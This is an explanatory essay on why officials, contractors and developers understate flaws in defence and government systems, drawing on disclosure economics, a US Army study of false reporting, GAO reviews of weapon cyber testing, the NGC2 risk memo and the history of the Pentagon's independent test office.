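# Incentives for Reporting Flaws in Government and Defence Systems

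## Why organisations understate flaws and what an incentive can change

Governments and armed forces depend on systems that few people understand in detail, such as missiles, benefit databases, air-traffic software and, increasingly, artificial intelligence. The people who build, test or operate these systems usually learn of defects first. Anyone who could order a repair, delay a purchase or warn users relies on them to report what they find, but they may lose money or a promotion by doing so. Economists have studied when sellers reveal bad news about their products, legal scholars how to get offenders to report themselves, and researchers inside the US Army why officers who value honesty sign false reports.

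A *flaw* is any defect, including unreliable behaviour by an AI model, that makes a system less secure, safe or effective than its suppliers or operators tell its users. A radar that misses small drones in rain has a flaw. A *vulnerability* is a flaw that an attacker can exploit, such as a maintenance port that still accepts the factory password. *Underplaying* a known flaw means not reporting it, or reporting it as smaller, rarer or more fully fixed than the evidence shows, for example by calling it "resolved" after a partial patch.

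### Who knows of a flaw, and whom they can tell

An engineer may notice a flaw while writing code or assembling a part, while testers look for flaws on purpose. Some testers form a *red team*, which acts as an adversary to find them. Others run *operational testing*, in which the intended users try a weapon or system under realistic conditions. The *programme office* is the government team responsible for delivering the system on time and within budget. The contractor knows what its own engineers found, and the department that owns the system holds the incident records. An AI developer is in much the same position as a contractor, except that nobody wrote its model's behaviour line by line. The developer therefore learns about the model's failures mainly by running it many times, and the customer sees few of those runs.

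*Disclosure* means telling someone outside the group that already knows about a flaw, so its meaning depends on who is told. An engineer can tell a superior, a contractor can tell the customer, a department can tell an overseer, and any of them can tell the public. Two American overseers matter most for defence. The Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) heads a Pentagon office that oversees operational testing and reports to the Secretary of Defense and Congress. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits the US government for Congress.

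Outsiders who find flaws can report them through a *vulnerability disclosure programme* (VDP), a standing channel that usually offers no payment, or a *bug bounty*, which pays for each valid vulnerability. Because hackers who fear arrest are unlikely to use either, such programmes often include a *safe harbour*, a promise not to prosecute or sue people who test and report within stated rules. Many organisations also produce a *self-assessment*, a score or certificate they give their own system. An outside auditor can check the score but may depend on the organisation for its fee. A *back-check*, an unannounced repeat measurement, can test whether the auditor reported truthfully.

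### Motives for underplaying, and the case for secrecy

A serious flaw found late in development forces a redesign, which breaks the schedule and budget on which superiors judge a programme office. It also gives legislators a reason to move the funds elsewhere. Short postings strengthen the motive to keep quiet, because an officer who holds a post for two or three years may leave before an unreported flaw causes a failure. If he reports it, he bears the delay himself, while his successor benefits from the repair.

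A contractor that admits a flaw may face a claim for damages, or lose the next contract to a rival that admitted less. An engineer may expect blame, because whoever finds a flaw often made it or works for the person who did. A department may fear embarrassment before the legislature and the press. An AI developer has customers and competitors to consider, and its flaws are easy to understate because, when a model misbehaves in three runs out of a hundred, somebody has to decide whether to call that rare. These motives are plausible given each party's incentives, but how often people act on them remains an open question.

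People can also understate a flaw in good faith because they think an attack exploiting it is unrealistic. Some American programme officials thought this about cyber attacks that had succeeded against their own weapons in tests. They may sometimes be right, since a test can give the attacker access that no enemy would have. But if dismissing a flaw would save an official a year's delay, someone who isn't responsible for the schedule should assess it too.

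Organisations have one legitimate reason to keep a flaw from the public. Announcing a vulnerability before it is repaired tells attackers where to aim, and repairing a system already in service may take months. But a department can classify a weakness in a missile and still give the full finding to the commander who relies on the missile, the office that must pay for the repair and an overseer with the right clearance. Classification does not excuse withholding or distorting the finding when people need it in order to act. The case for secrecy also weakens once the repair is in place. The public sees the same silence whether an organisation is protecting a system or understating its flaws, so an organisation with something to hide can falsely cite security.

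### A model of the decision to report

Suppose one person knows of a flaw and must either report it or stay silent. Let D be the harm that person suffers from reporting, through delay, blame or a damaged career. Let p be the chance that an unreported flaw comes to light, and L the penalty the person faces if it does. The person reports when D is less than p × L. The numbers in the table are illustrative and their unit is arbitrary.

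| Situation | Net cost of reporting | p | L | Expected cost of silence | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 0.1 | 40 | 4 | Silence |
| More checks | 10 | 0.3 | 40 | 12 | Report |
| Protection for the reporter | 3 | 0.1 | 40 | 4 | Report |
| Reward of 7 for reporting | 10 − 7 = 3 | 0.1 | 40 | 4 | Report |

Harsher punishment does little here on its own. With p at 0.1, L would have to exceed 100 before reporting became the better choice. Punishment can also backfire. Suppose the organisation punishes people for having a flaw, whether or not they reported it, and this adds 5 to both D and L. With p at 0.3, a person who used to report now compares 15 with 0.3 × 45 = 13.5 and stays silent. Those who report are certain to receive the extra blame, while those who hide the flaw receive it only with probability p, so it always makes silence more attractive. A penalty for concealment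 alone raises L without raising D.

The model leaves out conscience, and some people report flaws even when doing so hurts them. It also treats p as known, but in practice people have to guess it, and a person under pressure has reason to guess low.

More seriously, it starts too late, because somebody decides whether to look for a flaw before anyone knows of one. Suppose that a test costs 1 and has an even chance of finding a flaw, and keep the case in which p is 0.3 and the person would report. Testing then costs 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 6 on average. Not testing costs nothing if the rules punish only those who knew and kept quiet, because an official who never tested can truthfully claim not to have known when the flaw surfaces. A duty to report known flaws can therefore encourage officials not to test. Raising L does not help, since the rules never impose it on a person who did not test.

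Punishment alone would make testing the better choice only if the penalty for ignorance exceeded 40 (0.5 × 0.3 × 40 = 6), which is harsher than the penalty for deliberate concealment. Protection that cuts D to 3 reduces the average loss from testing to 2.5, but remaining ignorant still carries no loss. A reward larger than D can change the choice. At 13, the finder gains a net 3 per flaw, and testing brings an average net gain of 0.5. The alternative is to transfer the decision from the person whom the result would hurt to testers with their own mandate and budget.

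### Silence as bad news

Penalties might be unnecessary if the audience took silence for an admission. In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) imagined a seller of boxes that each hold between 0 and 100 apples. The seller knows the number and may say as little as he likes, but he cannot lie. If he says that a box holds at least six apples, buyers conclude that it holds exactly six, because with seven he would have earned more by saying "at least seven". If he says nothing, they conclude that the box is empty. Because a vague claim earns him only the lowest price consistent with it, he states the true number. The result holds even for a monopolist who will never meet the buyer again, which Grossman chose as the case where the seller has the most reason to mislead.

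*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reaches the same conclusion for a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and may conceal any of them but may not misreport them. The buyer cannot commit in advance to ignoring what he says. She must form a belief consistent with both his statements and his motives, and buy accordingly. In every equilibrium of this kind, the salesman conceals nothing that would change her purchase.

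Economists call this process unravelling. *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a set of Stanford teaching slides by Smith, illustrates it with student grades spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0. If only students above 3.8 show their grades, the rest average 2.9. Students between 2.9 and 3.8 then do better by showing theirs, which lowers the average of the remaining students to 2.45, and the process repeats down to the bottom of the class.

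Several of the assumptions behind this fail in government. If they held, a programme office that published no test results would in effect have published the worst ones. The first assumption is that nobody can lie, because anyone can check a statement afterwards without effort or expense. That is true of a count of apples but not of a readiness rating or a self-assessment, and most of the people who depend on a classified test result may never see it.

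The audience must also be willing to infer from silence that something is wrong, and able to act on that inference. The buyer in Grossman's model can spend his money elsewhere, but a ministry with a half-built warship cannot. Its leaders may also have defended the project in public, which would make them reluctant to draw the inference.

Even a sceptical and well-placed overseer has limited time. Milgrom considered a buyer who can take in only some of a salesman's data, and found an equilibrium in which the salesman always presents the most favourable items. The buyer isn't fooled, because she assumes that whatever he left out is no better than the weakest item he showed. But she never learns what he left out, and an overseer needs to know which parts of a system are broken to order repairs.

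Grossman also proposed warranties as a substitute for disclosure. If nobody can verify a product's quality but anyone can see it break down, a seller of good products will offer a full warranty, and a seller who offers less reveals that his products are worse. His proof requires that the chance of a breakdown depend only on the product's quality, but for a weapon it also depends on the crew and the enemy. A stealthy intrusion may also cause no visible breakdown, leaving no basis for a warranty claim.

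### When the audience cannot tell whether anyone tested

The most important assumption here is that the audience knows the sender is informed. Milgrom remarked that the buyer in his model can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", and he did not explore the case where the buyer cannot. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without changing what the firm later earns. In the version Smith sets out, the manager may have no information and cannot prove it if so, which means a manager with bad news can stay silent and be mistaken for one who has none.

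An illustrative calculation shows how much can hide. Let the quality of a system lie anywhere between 0 and 100 with equal likelihood, and let u be the chance that no test took place. The owner of a test result publishes it if it beats T, the quality that the audience assumes when it hears nothing. T must be the true average of the silent group, which mixes untested systems, worth 50 on average, with tested ones whose owners hid a result below T:

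T = [u × 50 + (1 − u) × (T/100) × (T/2)] / [u + (1 − u) × (T/100)]

If half of all systems go untested, T is about 41. If one in ten goes untested, T is about 24. An owner with a result of 30 would hide it in the first case and publish it in the second. If the audience knows that every system was tested, T falls to zero and owners disclose every result, as in Grossman's model. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* makes a similar point about tests that are sometimes inconclusive. A seller with a bad result stays silent, and buyers cannot distinguish that seller from one whose test was inconclusive.

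Government offices have many plausible reasons for reporting no test results. They postpone tests for lack of money or range time, and classification can conceal both a test and its result. Officials who avoid testing so that they have nothing to report also make it easier for colleagues to hide bad results, because overseers cannot easily tell the two groups apart. An overseer can remove much of this ambiguity by requiring a list of the tests that took place, even before seeing any results. Only overseers with a clearance should receive the list, because an enemy could also suspect a flaw when a listed test has no reported result.

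Organisations also have a reason to stay silent when disclosure would harm them. Smith's slides cover a model that Verrecchia published in 1983, in which revealing anything costs the firm a fixed amount, for instance because competitors learn from it. On the same scale of 0 to 100, and with everyone informed, a cost of 10 leads owners to hide every result below 20. Helping an attacker is a real drawback of the same kind, but it arises when a flaw is disclosed to the public and hardly at all when it is reported to an overseer in a secure room.

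These models do not fully describe companies either. Smith notes that managers often announce bad news, and cites an estimate by Bertomeu, Marinovic and Ma that such models cannot account for how often they do. He suggests that managers may want a reputation for candour, or fear lawsuits over late news. A reputation for candour should matter more to a civil servant who faces the same committee every year than to an officer who will be gone by the next hearing.

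### Lighter penalties for those who report themselves

Even when silence doesn't reveal that someone has something to hide, an authority can offer leniency in exchange for a report. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) considers people who may gain from a harmful act. An authority examines a fraction p of them, at some expense, and imposes a sanction s on those it catches. Offenders can instead report themselves and pay a smaller sanction r. An offender reports if r is no greater than p × s, which is the reporting model above with r as the only cost of reporting. If the authority sets r equal to p × s, offenders expect to pay the same either way, so the act becomes no more attractive. The authority also saves the expense of examining those who report.

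With L at 40, the matching sanction for a self-reporter is 4 when p is 0.1 and 12 when p is 0.3. Leniency should therefore be greatest where detection is least likely, though this may offend people who want offences treated alike however well they are hidden. Kaplow and Shavell thought that legal systems often give too small a reduction. They also mentioned in passing that reporting a toxic spill early can limit the damage. For a vulnerability that an enemy has not yet found, the time gained by early reporting may be worth more than the savings on enforcement.

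The argument holds only if the authority controls everything a person stands to lose by coming forward, which is seldom true inside a government office. Suppose that of the 10 units in D, 4 are formal discipline and 6 are lost standing with colleagues and superiors. A complete amnesty removes the 4, but the remaining 6 exceed the expected loss from silence, which is 4, so the person still says nothing. A tester may have done nothing wrong, and leniency does not help someone who faces no charge. Fines also have less effect when one public body pays them to another.

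Kaplow and Shavell gave three explanations for why some people still do not report their own violations. The reduction in penalty may be too small. People may underestimate the risk or not realise they have committed a violation, as when a firm does not know that a chemical it uses is regulated. Others know from their own circumstances that detection is unlikely, which is presumably true of many people who do classified work. Kaplow and Shavell added that self-reporting may not save any enforcement resources where enforcement consists of watching, as with police at a roadside, because the same number of officers is needed regardless of who confesses. The same is probably true of continuous network monitoring.

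### False reports in the US Army

In *Lying to Ourselves*, Wong and Gerras (2015) studied the US Army, where people sign a great many statements that few readers check. Both were retired Army officers on the staff of the US Army War College. They report talking with scores of officers and some civilians: captains at two bases, majors at Fort Leavenworth, staff officers in the Pentagon, and former battalion and brigade commanders.

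A 2002 Army War College study found that company commanders had to fit 297 days of mandatory training into 256 available days. Ten years later, the Army's Inspector General visited 16 locations and found that companies preparing to deploy could not finish every required task at any of them. Superiors seldom accepted a report of non-compliance, so someone had to report tasks as complete when they were not.

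Officers began most discussions with denials, but after about twenty minutes they spoke of "fudging" and "checking the box", and then gave examples. In one unit, the brightest member of a nine-man squad took an online course nine times, once for each man. That example is trivial, but others involved real flaws. A captain had reported for months that 90 per cent of his vehicles were ready, knowing that they would break down if ordered to move. Commanders abroad rated the readiness of partner forces low on arrival and higher before leaving, a pattern that short postings reward. The ratings therefore followed the American unit's deployment and gave superiors little information about the partner.

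The officers' accounts show why D in the reporting model was high. The Army was shrinking and looking for people to let go, and a company commander who honestly reported 85 per cent would stand out when all his peers reported 100. One officer compared his colleagues to vultures around the man who had told the truth. The chance of discovery hardly mattered, because the recipients already knew the figures were unreliable. "Nobody believes the data," a Pentagon staff officer said, and another recalled sending up the same sort of figures in his previous post.

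That last finding fits poorly with the theory that silence is read as bad news. The Pentagon audience was as sceptical as Milgrom's buyer, but officers were still not candid, because they could misreport and no one verified their figures. General disbelief may even make the problem worse, because if readers privately take 15 points off every score, an honest 85 looks like 70.

The officers mostly justified inaccurate reports by saying that the requirements were stupid. Several said that they reported accurately when a commander needed the information for a decision, and loosely when a requirement seemed "dumb". Wong and Gerras objected that officers disagreed about which requirements were dumb. Some thought it acceptable not to report the accidental firing of a weapon, while others, especially in the combat arms, thought it a serious breach of discipline. One captain falsified a report of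 how far a lieutenant had been from a bomb blast, so that the Army would not evacuate the lieutenant for a possible brain injury while the unit was changing over. The captain believed that his soldiers would die without a leader. Programme officials who dismiss a test as unrealistic reason similarly, and may be equally sincere.

The study had no random sample and no count of answers, so it cannot show how common any of this was. Its claim that most Army officers routinely lie goes further than a set of discussions can support. The researchers also pressed for specifics, which may have encouraged some participants to supply them. But a questionnaire would probably have recorded only the denials of the first twenty minutes, and a 1970 War College study had already called inaccurate reporting "rampant".

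Wong and Gerras recommended that the Army impose fewer requirements and that commanders strive for 100 per cent but accept a report of 85. They also wanted the Army to stop using an officer's signature to verify minor matters that it could check by sampling or audit. In the model, accepting an honest 85 lowers D, and sampling raises p. Sampling is of little use if commanders still expect 100 per cent, because the Army will catch more false reports without making true ones any safer to send.

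## Weapon programmes that discounted their own cyber tests

The Army officers whom Wong and Gerras interviewed reported their own readiness figures, so they could distort them. A programme office has less control over a cyber test, because a separate team tries to break into the weapon and records what happens. But the office can still avoid the test, dispute the result or leave the vulnerabilities unfixed. GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) gives examples of all three.

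### What GAO examined and what it withheld

The Senate Armed Services Committee asked for the review, which GAO conducted from July 2017 to October 2018. At the time, the Pentagon planned to spend about $1.66 trillion on its major weapons. GAO read the reports of cyber tests from 2012 to 2017 on selected weapons under development, including at least one programme from each service. It also interviewed DOT&E, the services' own test organisations, the National Security Agency (NSA) and officials from nine programme offices. GAO chose the nine to cover every service and to include heavily networked weapons, but warned that they were not a representative sample.

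GAO did not name any weapon, programme office or test report. It deliberately kept some examples vague, and the Pentagon reviewed the report for security before publication. Congress was to receive a classified briefing. Outsiders therefore cannot check how typical the examples are, or whether the programmes later fixed the weapons. Operational tests come late in development, but usually early enough to fix some flaws before troops receive the weapon. Because weapons take years to build, the results mostly reflect how the Pentagon worked before 2014, when it began to take cybersecurity more seriously.

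### What the testers found

Nearly every major programme that underwent operational testing in those years had mission-critical vulnerabilities, which could stop the weapon from doing its job. One two-person team gained initial access to a weapon system in an hour and full control of it in a day. Another team took over the operators' terminals and could watch their screens in real time. A third copied 100 gigabytes of data. The teams used basic to moderately advanced tools, and in some cases just scanning a system caused parts of it to shut down. Some programmes did better, including one whose weapon kept out remote attackers, though not people who could get physically close to it.

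A Pentagon test official told GAO that the time taken to crack a password is a poor measure of security, since a difference of hours or days matters little to an adversary with months to spend. That is a fair criticism of the measure, but it does not mean the weapons are any safer, because the same adversary would also have time to find vulnerabilities that the testers missed.

Operators often did not notice that testers had broken in. One team worked inside a system for several weeks undetected, and another went unnoticed even though it deliberately made its activity conspicuous. When testers rebooted one weapon, its operators suspected nothing, because it often crashed without explanation. In another system, the intrusion alarm worked correctly but was always "red", so people had learned to ignore it. A lack of attack reports from users is therefore weak evidence that a weapon has not been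 attacked.

Earlier assessments had already identified some of the vulnerabilities. An assessment of one weapon had found 20, and the programme had corrected one of them by the next test, when testers used the same vulnerabilities to take control. Officials said they had identified a solution but had not implemented it because of contractor error. In another weapon, testers exploited ten previously identified vulnerabilities.

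Repairs can be slow for good reasons. One programme was supposed to install software patches within 21 days of release, but fully testing a patch on a complex weapon can take months, and some deployed weapons must return to particular locations for updates. The officials with 19 uncorrected vulnerabilities did not give that explanation. Testers had already reported the flaws to the programme office, so better protection or pay for reporting would not have helped. Someone also needed the power to delay the programme until it fixed the flaws.

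### Why officials discounted the results

Many of the programme officials GAO met said their systems were secure, including some whose systems had never had a cyber assessment. GAO recorded their reasons but did not try to establish their motives, so classifying those reasons as ignorance, fair objection or incentive is a matter of judgement.

Some officials called the tests unrealistic. One programme complained that testers had received more information and access than an adversary would have. Another said testers had asked for design details, and that a test was unrealistic if the programme office had to point out the weak spots. Test organisations and the NSA replied that a real adversary has more time and money than a test team, and that the extra help partly makes up for the difference.

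This is the most reasonable of the objections, but it covers less than the officials wanted. It bears on how likely an enemy is to get in, and much less on what an intruder could do once inside. Inside access is also plausible. In the 2014 attack on the Office of Personnel Management, which keeps the US government's staff records, intruders logged in with a contractor's credentials and stayed for at least 14 months. Some testers had also defeated a weapon's defences with free, publicly available information or software. An office that doubted a result could ask for a second test without the disputed help. If it asks only for permission to ignore the first test, it is more likely to be worried about its schedule than about the test's realism.

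Other officials relied on a list of security controls, the safeguards that Pentagon rules require. Officials at one agency were confident in their systems but could point to no test results, and offered the list instead. Such a list shows which safeguards exist but not whether they work. One weapon restricted users' actions by role, for example, but its internal communications were unencrypted, so an ordinary user could obtain an administrator's password. Confusing the presence of a safeguard with its effectiveness seems to come mainly from ignorance, but the mistake is convenient because completing a list takes a programme closer to approval, while a penetration test may send it back for redesign.

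Several officials misunderstood the threat. They thought weapons were safer than other computer systems because weapons typically had no direct connection to the internet, but signals can also enter through radio and radar receivers, and an attacker can reach one system through another connected to it. Pentagon officials admitted that a programme office might not know which industrial control systems (computers that run equipment such as a ship's engines) its own weapon contained. Most of the programmes and test organisations that GAO interviewed had trouble hiring or keeping people with the right skills, so officials had few colleagues who could correct their mistakes.

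The clearest sign of an incentive comes from DOT&E and the services' test agencies, which told GAO that before 2014 programme offices had tried to avoid cyber assessments, arguing that they had no cybersecurity requirements. The Pentagon measures a programme against its key performance parameters, the most important capabilities that the weapon must have. Until a few years before the review, the Pentagon's main requirements policy did not require programmes to include the ability to survive a cyber attack among them. A test could therefore take up an office's time and money without helping it to meet any target. Such an office matches the official in the reporting model who gains by never looking. The testers were not neutral, since the offices were avoiding them, but the requirements policy supports their account of the incentive.

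Some systems also went untested because of concern that a test would interfere with operations. That concern had some basis, since one test had to stop for safety reasons after the team scanned the system. But a weapon that becomes unsafe when scanned has a serious flaw, and testers could look for it at less risk on a laboratory copy.

### How a limited test can make a programme look secure

Most assessments lasted between a few days and a few weeks. One team had only 41 hours with a system because outside events cut its test short. With so little time, testers look for the easiest way in and do not try to list every vulnerability. DOT&E observed that longer tests generally find more.

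The tests that GAO reviewed were also narrow in scope. They generally left out industrial control systems and did not cover counterfeit parts. One test team was not allowed to attack the contractor's corporate network, which the weapon used. Another could not use classified networks, and a third worked in a laboratory where it had to simulate the weapon's outside connections. Each restriction had a practical justification, but an intruder would not respect them. Exempting the contractor's network is strange because spies are known to target defence contractors.

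Suppose a weapon has 100 vulnerabilities and a short test finds 20. If the programme office repairs all 20, it can truthfully report that it has fixed everything the testers found, while 80 remain. Another office that allowed a longer test and learned of 60 would look three times as bad, even if its weapon were safer. Overseers who compare programmes by the number of known vulnerabilities therefore reward offices for keeping tests short. To interpret the count, they need to know how long the testers had and what they were not allowed to test.

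### How classification kept lessons from other programmes

The Pentagon often failed to pass classified findings to the people who had to act on them. It had no department-wide guidance on classifying cyber vulnerabilities, but it typically treated those in weapons already in service as Top Secret or higher. Officials in the Office of the Secretary of Defense who were assessing weapons for vulnerabilities could not share specific findings with other programmes. One office running a heavily networked weapon had no information about vulnerabilities in the systems connected to it. Some people who operated or defended weapons lacked the necessary clearances, and some Navy ships had no facilities to receive or store such material.

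Experts told GAO that, because of secrecy, designers could repeat a known mistake in a new weapon because nobody had told them it had made an older one vulnerable. Secrecy also contributed to the ignorance that officials had shown in interviews. If an enemy attacked a weapon, the intelligence agencies would not give its programme office the details, so an official who thought the testers' methods far-fetched had little chance of learning that somebody had used them. GAO accepted that the Pentagon had reason to favour protecting information over sharing it, given the long record of espionage against defence contractors.

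### What changed after 2018

GAO made no recommendations in 2018 but planned to keep reviewing the subject. Since 2014 the Pentagon had issued or revised at least 15 policies and guidance documents, one of which required operational tests of major weapons to treat cyber threats as rigorously as other threats. Congress had told the Pentagon to evaluate every weapon system by the end of 2019. GAO thought it was too early to judge the effect, and had reason to be wary of official claims of progress. In 2017 it had reported that the Pentagon's chief cyber adviser had closed a task on assessing weapon systems. GAO asked the adviser to consider whether tasks had been implemented before closing them, and to recheck those already marked complete.

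By June 2020, GAO was calling the programmes' cybersecurity work "inconsistent", Doubleday (2020) reported in the trade publication Inside Cybersecurity. GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2021) found that the programmes it selected had carried out or planned more cyber testing during development than earlier programmes had. However, three of the five programmes whose documents it reviewed had signed contracts with no cybersecurity requirements. Contractors are responsible only for what the contract specifies, so a programme office that later wants a vulnerability repaired may have to pay extra. This gives the office one more reason to doubt that the vulnerability matters.

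Only the Air Force had service-wide guidance on putting such requirements into contracts, and GAO recommended that the other services write their own. The Army issued its guidance in March 2022. The Navy revised its acquisition rules a month later but did not address contracts. In May 2026, Navy officials said they expected to finish the guidance for the Navy and the Marine Corps by the end of fiscal year 2028, more than seven years after the recommendation.

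In December 2025 GAO made 13 recommendations on weapon testing, including that testers should help shape a programme's acquisition strategy. The Pentagon agreed fully with seven and rejected one. By June 2026, staff cuts had reduced DOT&E's capacity to oversee tests, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026).

GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), published in July, covers 104 of the costliest programmes and counts how many completed key cyber assessments before the relevant programme events. The count helps show whether programme offices are avoiding assessments, but an office can complete one and still leave 19 of 20 vulnerabilities unfixed. GAO also found that major programmes now take over 12 years on average to deliver a capability, and that several had postponed interim milestones or failed to set new delivery dates. Offices that are slow to admit delays are unlikely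 to welcome test results that would cause more.

Outsiders can therefore confirm mostly changes to the rules: requirements that mention cyber attacks, more tests, and guidance on contracts in two of the four services GAO reviewed. The Pentagon classifies vulnerabilities in weapons already in service, so the public cannot tell how many of those found between 2012 and 2017 remain.

### The Army's memo on its new battlefield network

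A leaked memo gave the public a rare look at one named system, the Army's Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), which connects soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders with real-time data. In 2025 the Army awarded a $100 million contract for a prototype to Anduril, a maker of drones and military software, whose partners included Microsoft and the data analytics company Palantir. Anduril boasted that the prototype was working in a battlefield test eight weeks after the award.

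On 5 September 2025 Gabriele Chiulli, chief technology officer in the office of the Army's chief information officer, wrote that the Army should treat the platform as "very high risk". Reuters' *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk,’ U.S. army memo* (2025) reports Chiulli's warning that any authorised user could reach all applications and data regardless of clearance, and that the system kept no log of what users did. The platform also hosted outside companies' applications that the Army had not assessed for security. One had 25 serious vulnerabilities in its code, and three others each had more than 200 still to be assessed. Pomerleau's *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype* quotes Chiulli's description of "a rush to get capabilities into the system" without proper oversight.

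Chiulli's position may help to explain the bluntness. Chiulli was the prototype's authorising official, the person who formally accepts responsibility for running a system at a given level of risk. A programme manager may save a year by playing down a vulnerability, but an authorising official who does so takes the blame for whatever follows. The Army had in effect given the decision to someone who risked more by staying silent than by speaking up.

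The memo was internal and did not become public for almost four weeks. On 30 September, Anduril published an article praising the system's performance in a live-fire exercise in Colorado. The trade publication Breaking Defense, which had obtained the memo, reported on it the next day, as Collins (2025) noted, and Reuters followed on 3 October.

Anduril did not dispute the findings, but called the memo "an outdated snapshot" and said it had already dealt with the concerns in the normal course of development. Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its own platform. That may be true, since Chiulli's criticisms concerned NGC2 as a whole and the applications it hosted. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, described the memo as part of a process for sorting and reducing vulnerabilities. He told Reuters that many of the problems had taken only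 days or weeks to fix and that he thought only one application still had problems.

That would be far quicker than the repairs GAO described, which is plausible because a software prototype is easier to change than a missile in service. If Garciga was right about the timing, much of the work may have preceded the leak, and the internal warning would then have worked without publicity. But the Army and its contractors, who all wanted the programme to continue, gave these assurances without a published retest.

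The Washington Times (2025) reported that in December 2025 Congress considered withholding half of NGC2's development funds until it had proof that the system worked. By August 2026 the U.S. Army described the system as "ready to scale". Officials quoted in Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) said that every application now undergoes code scans, risk assessments and technical reviews before it enters operational use, and that Army Cyber Command had assessed the system's defences alongside testing over the past year. Those reviews directly address Chiulli's complaint about unassessed applications, but the officials' descriptions do not include test results that would show whether the reviews catch enough.

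### Publicity for failed tests

According to Reuters, Palantir's shares closed 7.5 per cent lower on the day the agency published its story. One day's trading cannot show how much of the fall was due to the memo, but a contractor watching the price would have noticed that the fall coincided with the story.

Anduril faced more bad press that November. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* summarised mishaps described in The Wall Street Journal's *‘We Do Fail … a Lot’* (2025) and a Reuters investigation. More than a dozen drone boats idled in May after failing to follow instructions. In August an interceptor drone crashed and started a 22-acre fire in Oregon. Two of the company's Altius drones crashed during Air Force tests in November. Ukrainian soldiers also complained that its Ghost reconnaissance drone struggled against Russian jamming.

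Anduril replied that finding failures is the purpose of testing. "We do fail … a lot," it wrote. Defence Industry Europe's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests* also quotes the company's complaint that reporters had taken "a small handful of alleged setbacks" out of context. Its chief executive, Brian Schimpf, told Albergotti (2025) that established defence contractors were "fighting dirty". Hart, in *Yes, Blowing Shit Up Is How We Build*, argued that the Cold War press understood that an explosion is better on the test range than on the battlefield. She is not a neutral judge, because she wrote a book with Palantir's chief technology officer.

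The company has a point about tests. If one firm fails 20 of 1,000 tests and another fails five of 20, a newspaper that counts failures will make the first look four times as bad, although its failure rate is 2% and the second's is 25%. If customers and investors react to such counts, the easiest way for a firm to protect itself is to test less or choose tests it expects to pass. Government officials may also soften warnings like Chiulli's in case they leak.

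This defence does not cover the reported use in Ukraine, where soldiers facing Russian jamming were not running a test and needed to know the drone's limits beforehand. Reuters reported a gap between Anduril's claims of battlefield readiness and how some of its drones performed. In March 2025 the company's founder, Palmer Luckey, had said that Altius drones had destroyed Russian targets worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Since Anduril advertises its successes in combat, it can't reasonably expect reporters to treat its failures as a private matter for engineers.

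Reporters could reduce the harm by giving the number of tests along with the failures, and by asking whether the firm had told its customers and fixed the fault. Firms would first have to release those figures, including unflattering ones. The coverage of Anduril does not show that bad press has led anyone to test less, so the deterrent effect remains a prediction. A company that wants gentler coverage would benefit if people believed it.

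## The Pentagon's independent test office, from its founding to the withdrawal of its reports

Congress created DOT&E in 1983 because it wanted a more regular source of information about weapon failures than newspapers, which can report only the ones they happen to hear about. The office is inside the Pentagon, but its director is not responsible for delivering any weapon and must report the results of operational tests to Congress every year. The public could also read much of this information. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut most of its staff, and in July 2026 its director removed 25 years of annual reports from the public website.

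### Why Congress wanted its own source

American troops fought in Vietnam with M16 rifles that jammed. The military knew about the jamming and about problems with the ammunition, but left them unresolved during testing in its rush to issue the rifle, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Why would the Pentagon want to hide weapons testing results?*. The Sergeant York, a radar-guided gun meant to protect Army tanks from aircraft, later did badly enough in tests to embarrass the Army. *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, a fact sheet by the watchdog Project On Government Oversight (POGO), cites both weapons as reasons for creating the Pentagon's independent test office.

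Dishonesty had made the failures worse. The Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2022), a Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, says Pentagon officials and GAO had exposed rigged tests and falsified reports. The Senate voted 91 to 5 for the new office. The defence analyst Dan Grazier told Breaking Defense (2022) that leaders of the services and the arms industry objected furiously, but that members of Congress knew they were not getting the truth about new weapons.

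In 1986 Congress added live-fire testing to the office's duties. Testers shoot at a vehicle or aircraft to learn whether it and its crew would survive. The Army had run unrealistic survivability tests on the Bradley, an armoured vehicle that carries infantry, which caused a scandal.

### How the design protects candour

The services still run their own operational tests. Defense-Aerospace's *Pentagon Restructures Testing Office and Oversight List, Prompting Questions Over XM7 Testing* describes DOT&E's role as approving the test plans, reviewing the results and reporting to Congress. The office also keeps an oversight list of the programmes it follows. Approving the plan matters as much as reviewing the result, because a service that set its own test conditions could choose ones under which its weapon would pass.

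Because the director reports directly to the Secretary and Congress, programme managers cannot soften a finding before it gets there. A failed test delays the programme manager's weapon but not the director's work, so D in the reporting model is much smaller for the director.

If the annual report contains restricted material, federal law also requires the director to send Congress an unclassified version at the same time, with no limits on its distribution. A separate 2011 law requires the Pentagon to post such reports online, according to Greg Williams of the Project On Government Oversight, quoted in *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026), a Bloomberg story in The Straits Times. Publication makes it harder for legislators to ignore bad results, because voters and reporters can read them too.

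Michael Gilmore, director from 2009 to 2017, used this independence in July 2015. The Marine Corps was about to declare its version of the F-35 fighter ready for combat, based partly on a trial that May aboard the assault ship USS Wasp. Gilmore wrote in a memo that the trial had not been an operational test in any sense and could not show that the aircraft was fit for even limited combat. For example, the flight deck had held none of the other types of aircraft that normally share it. DOT&E can report its disagreement to decision-makers but cannot overrule them, and the Marines declared the fighter ready at the end of the month.

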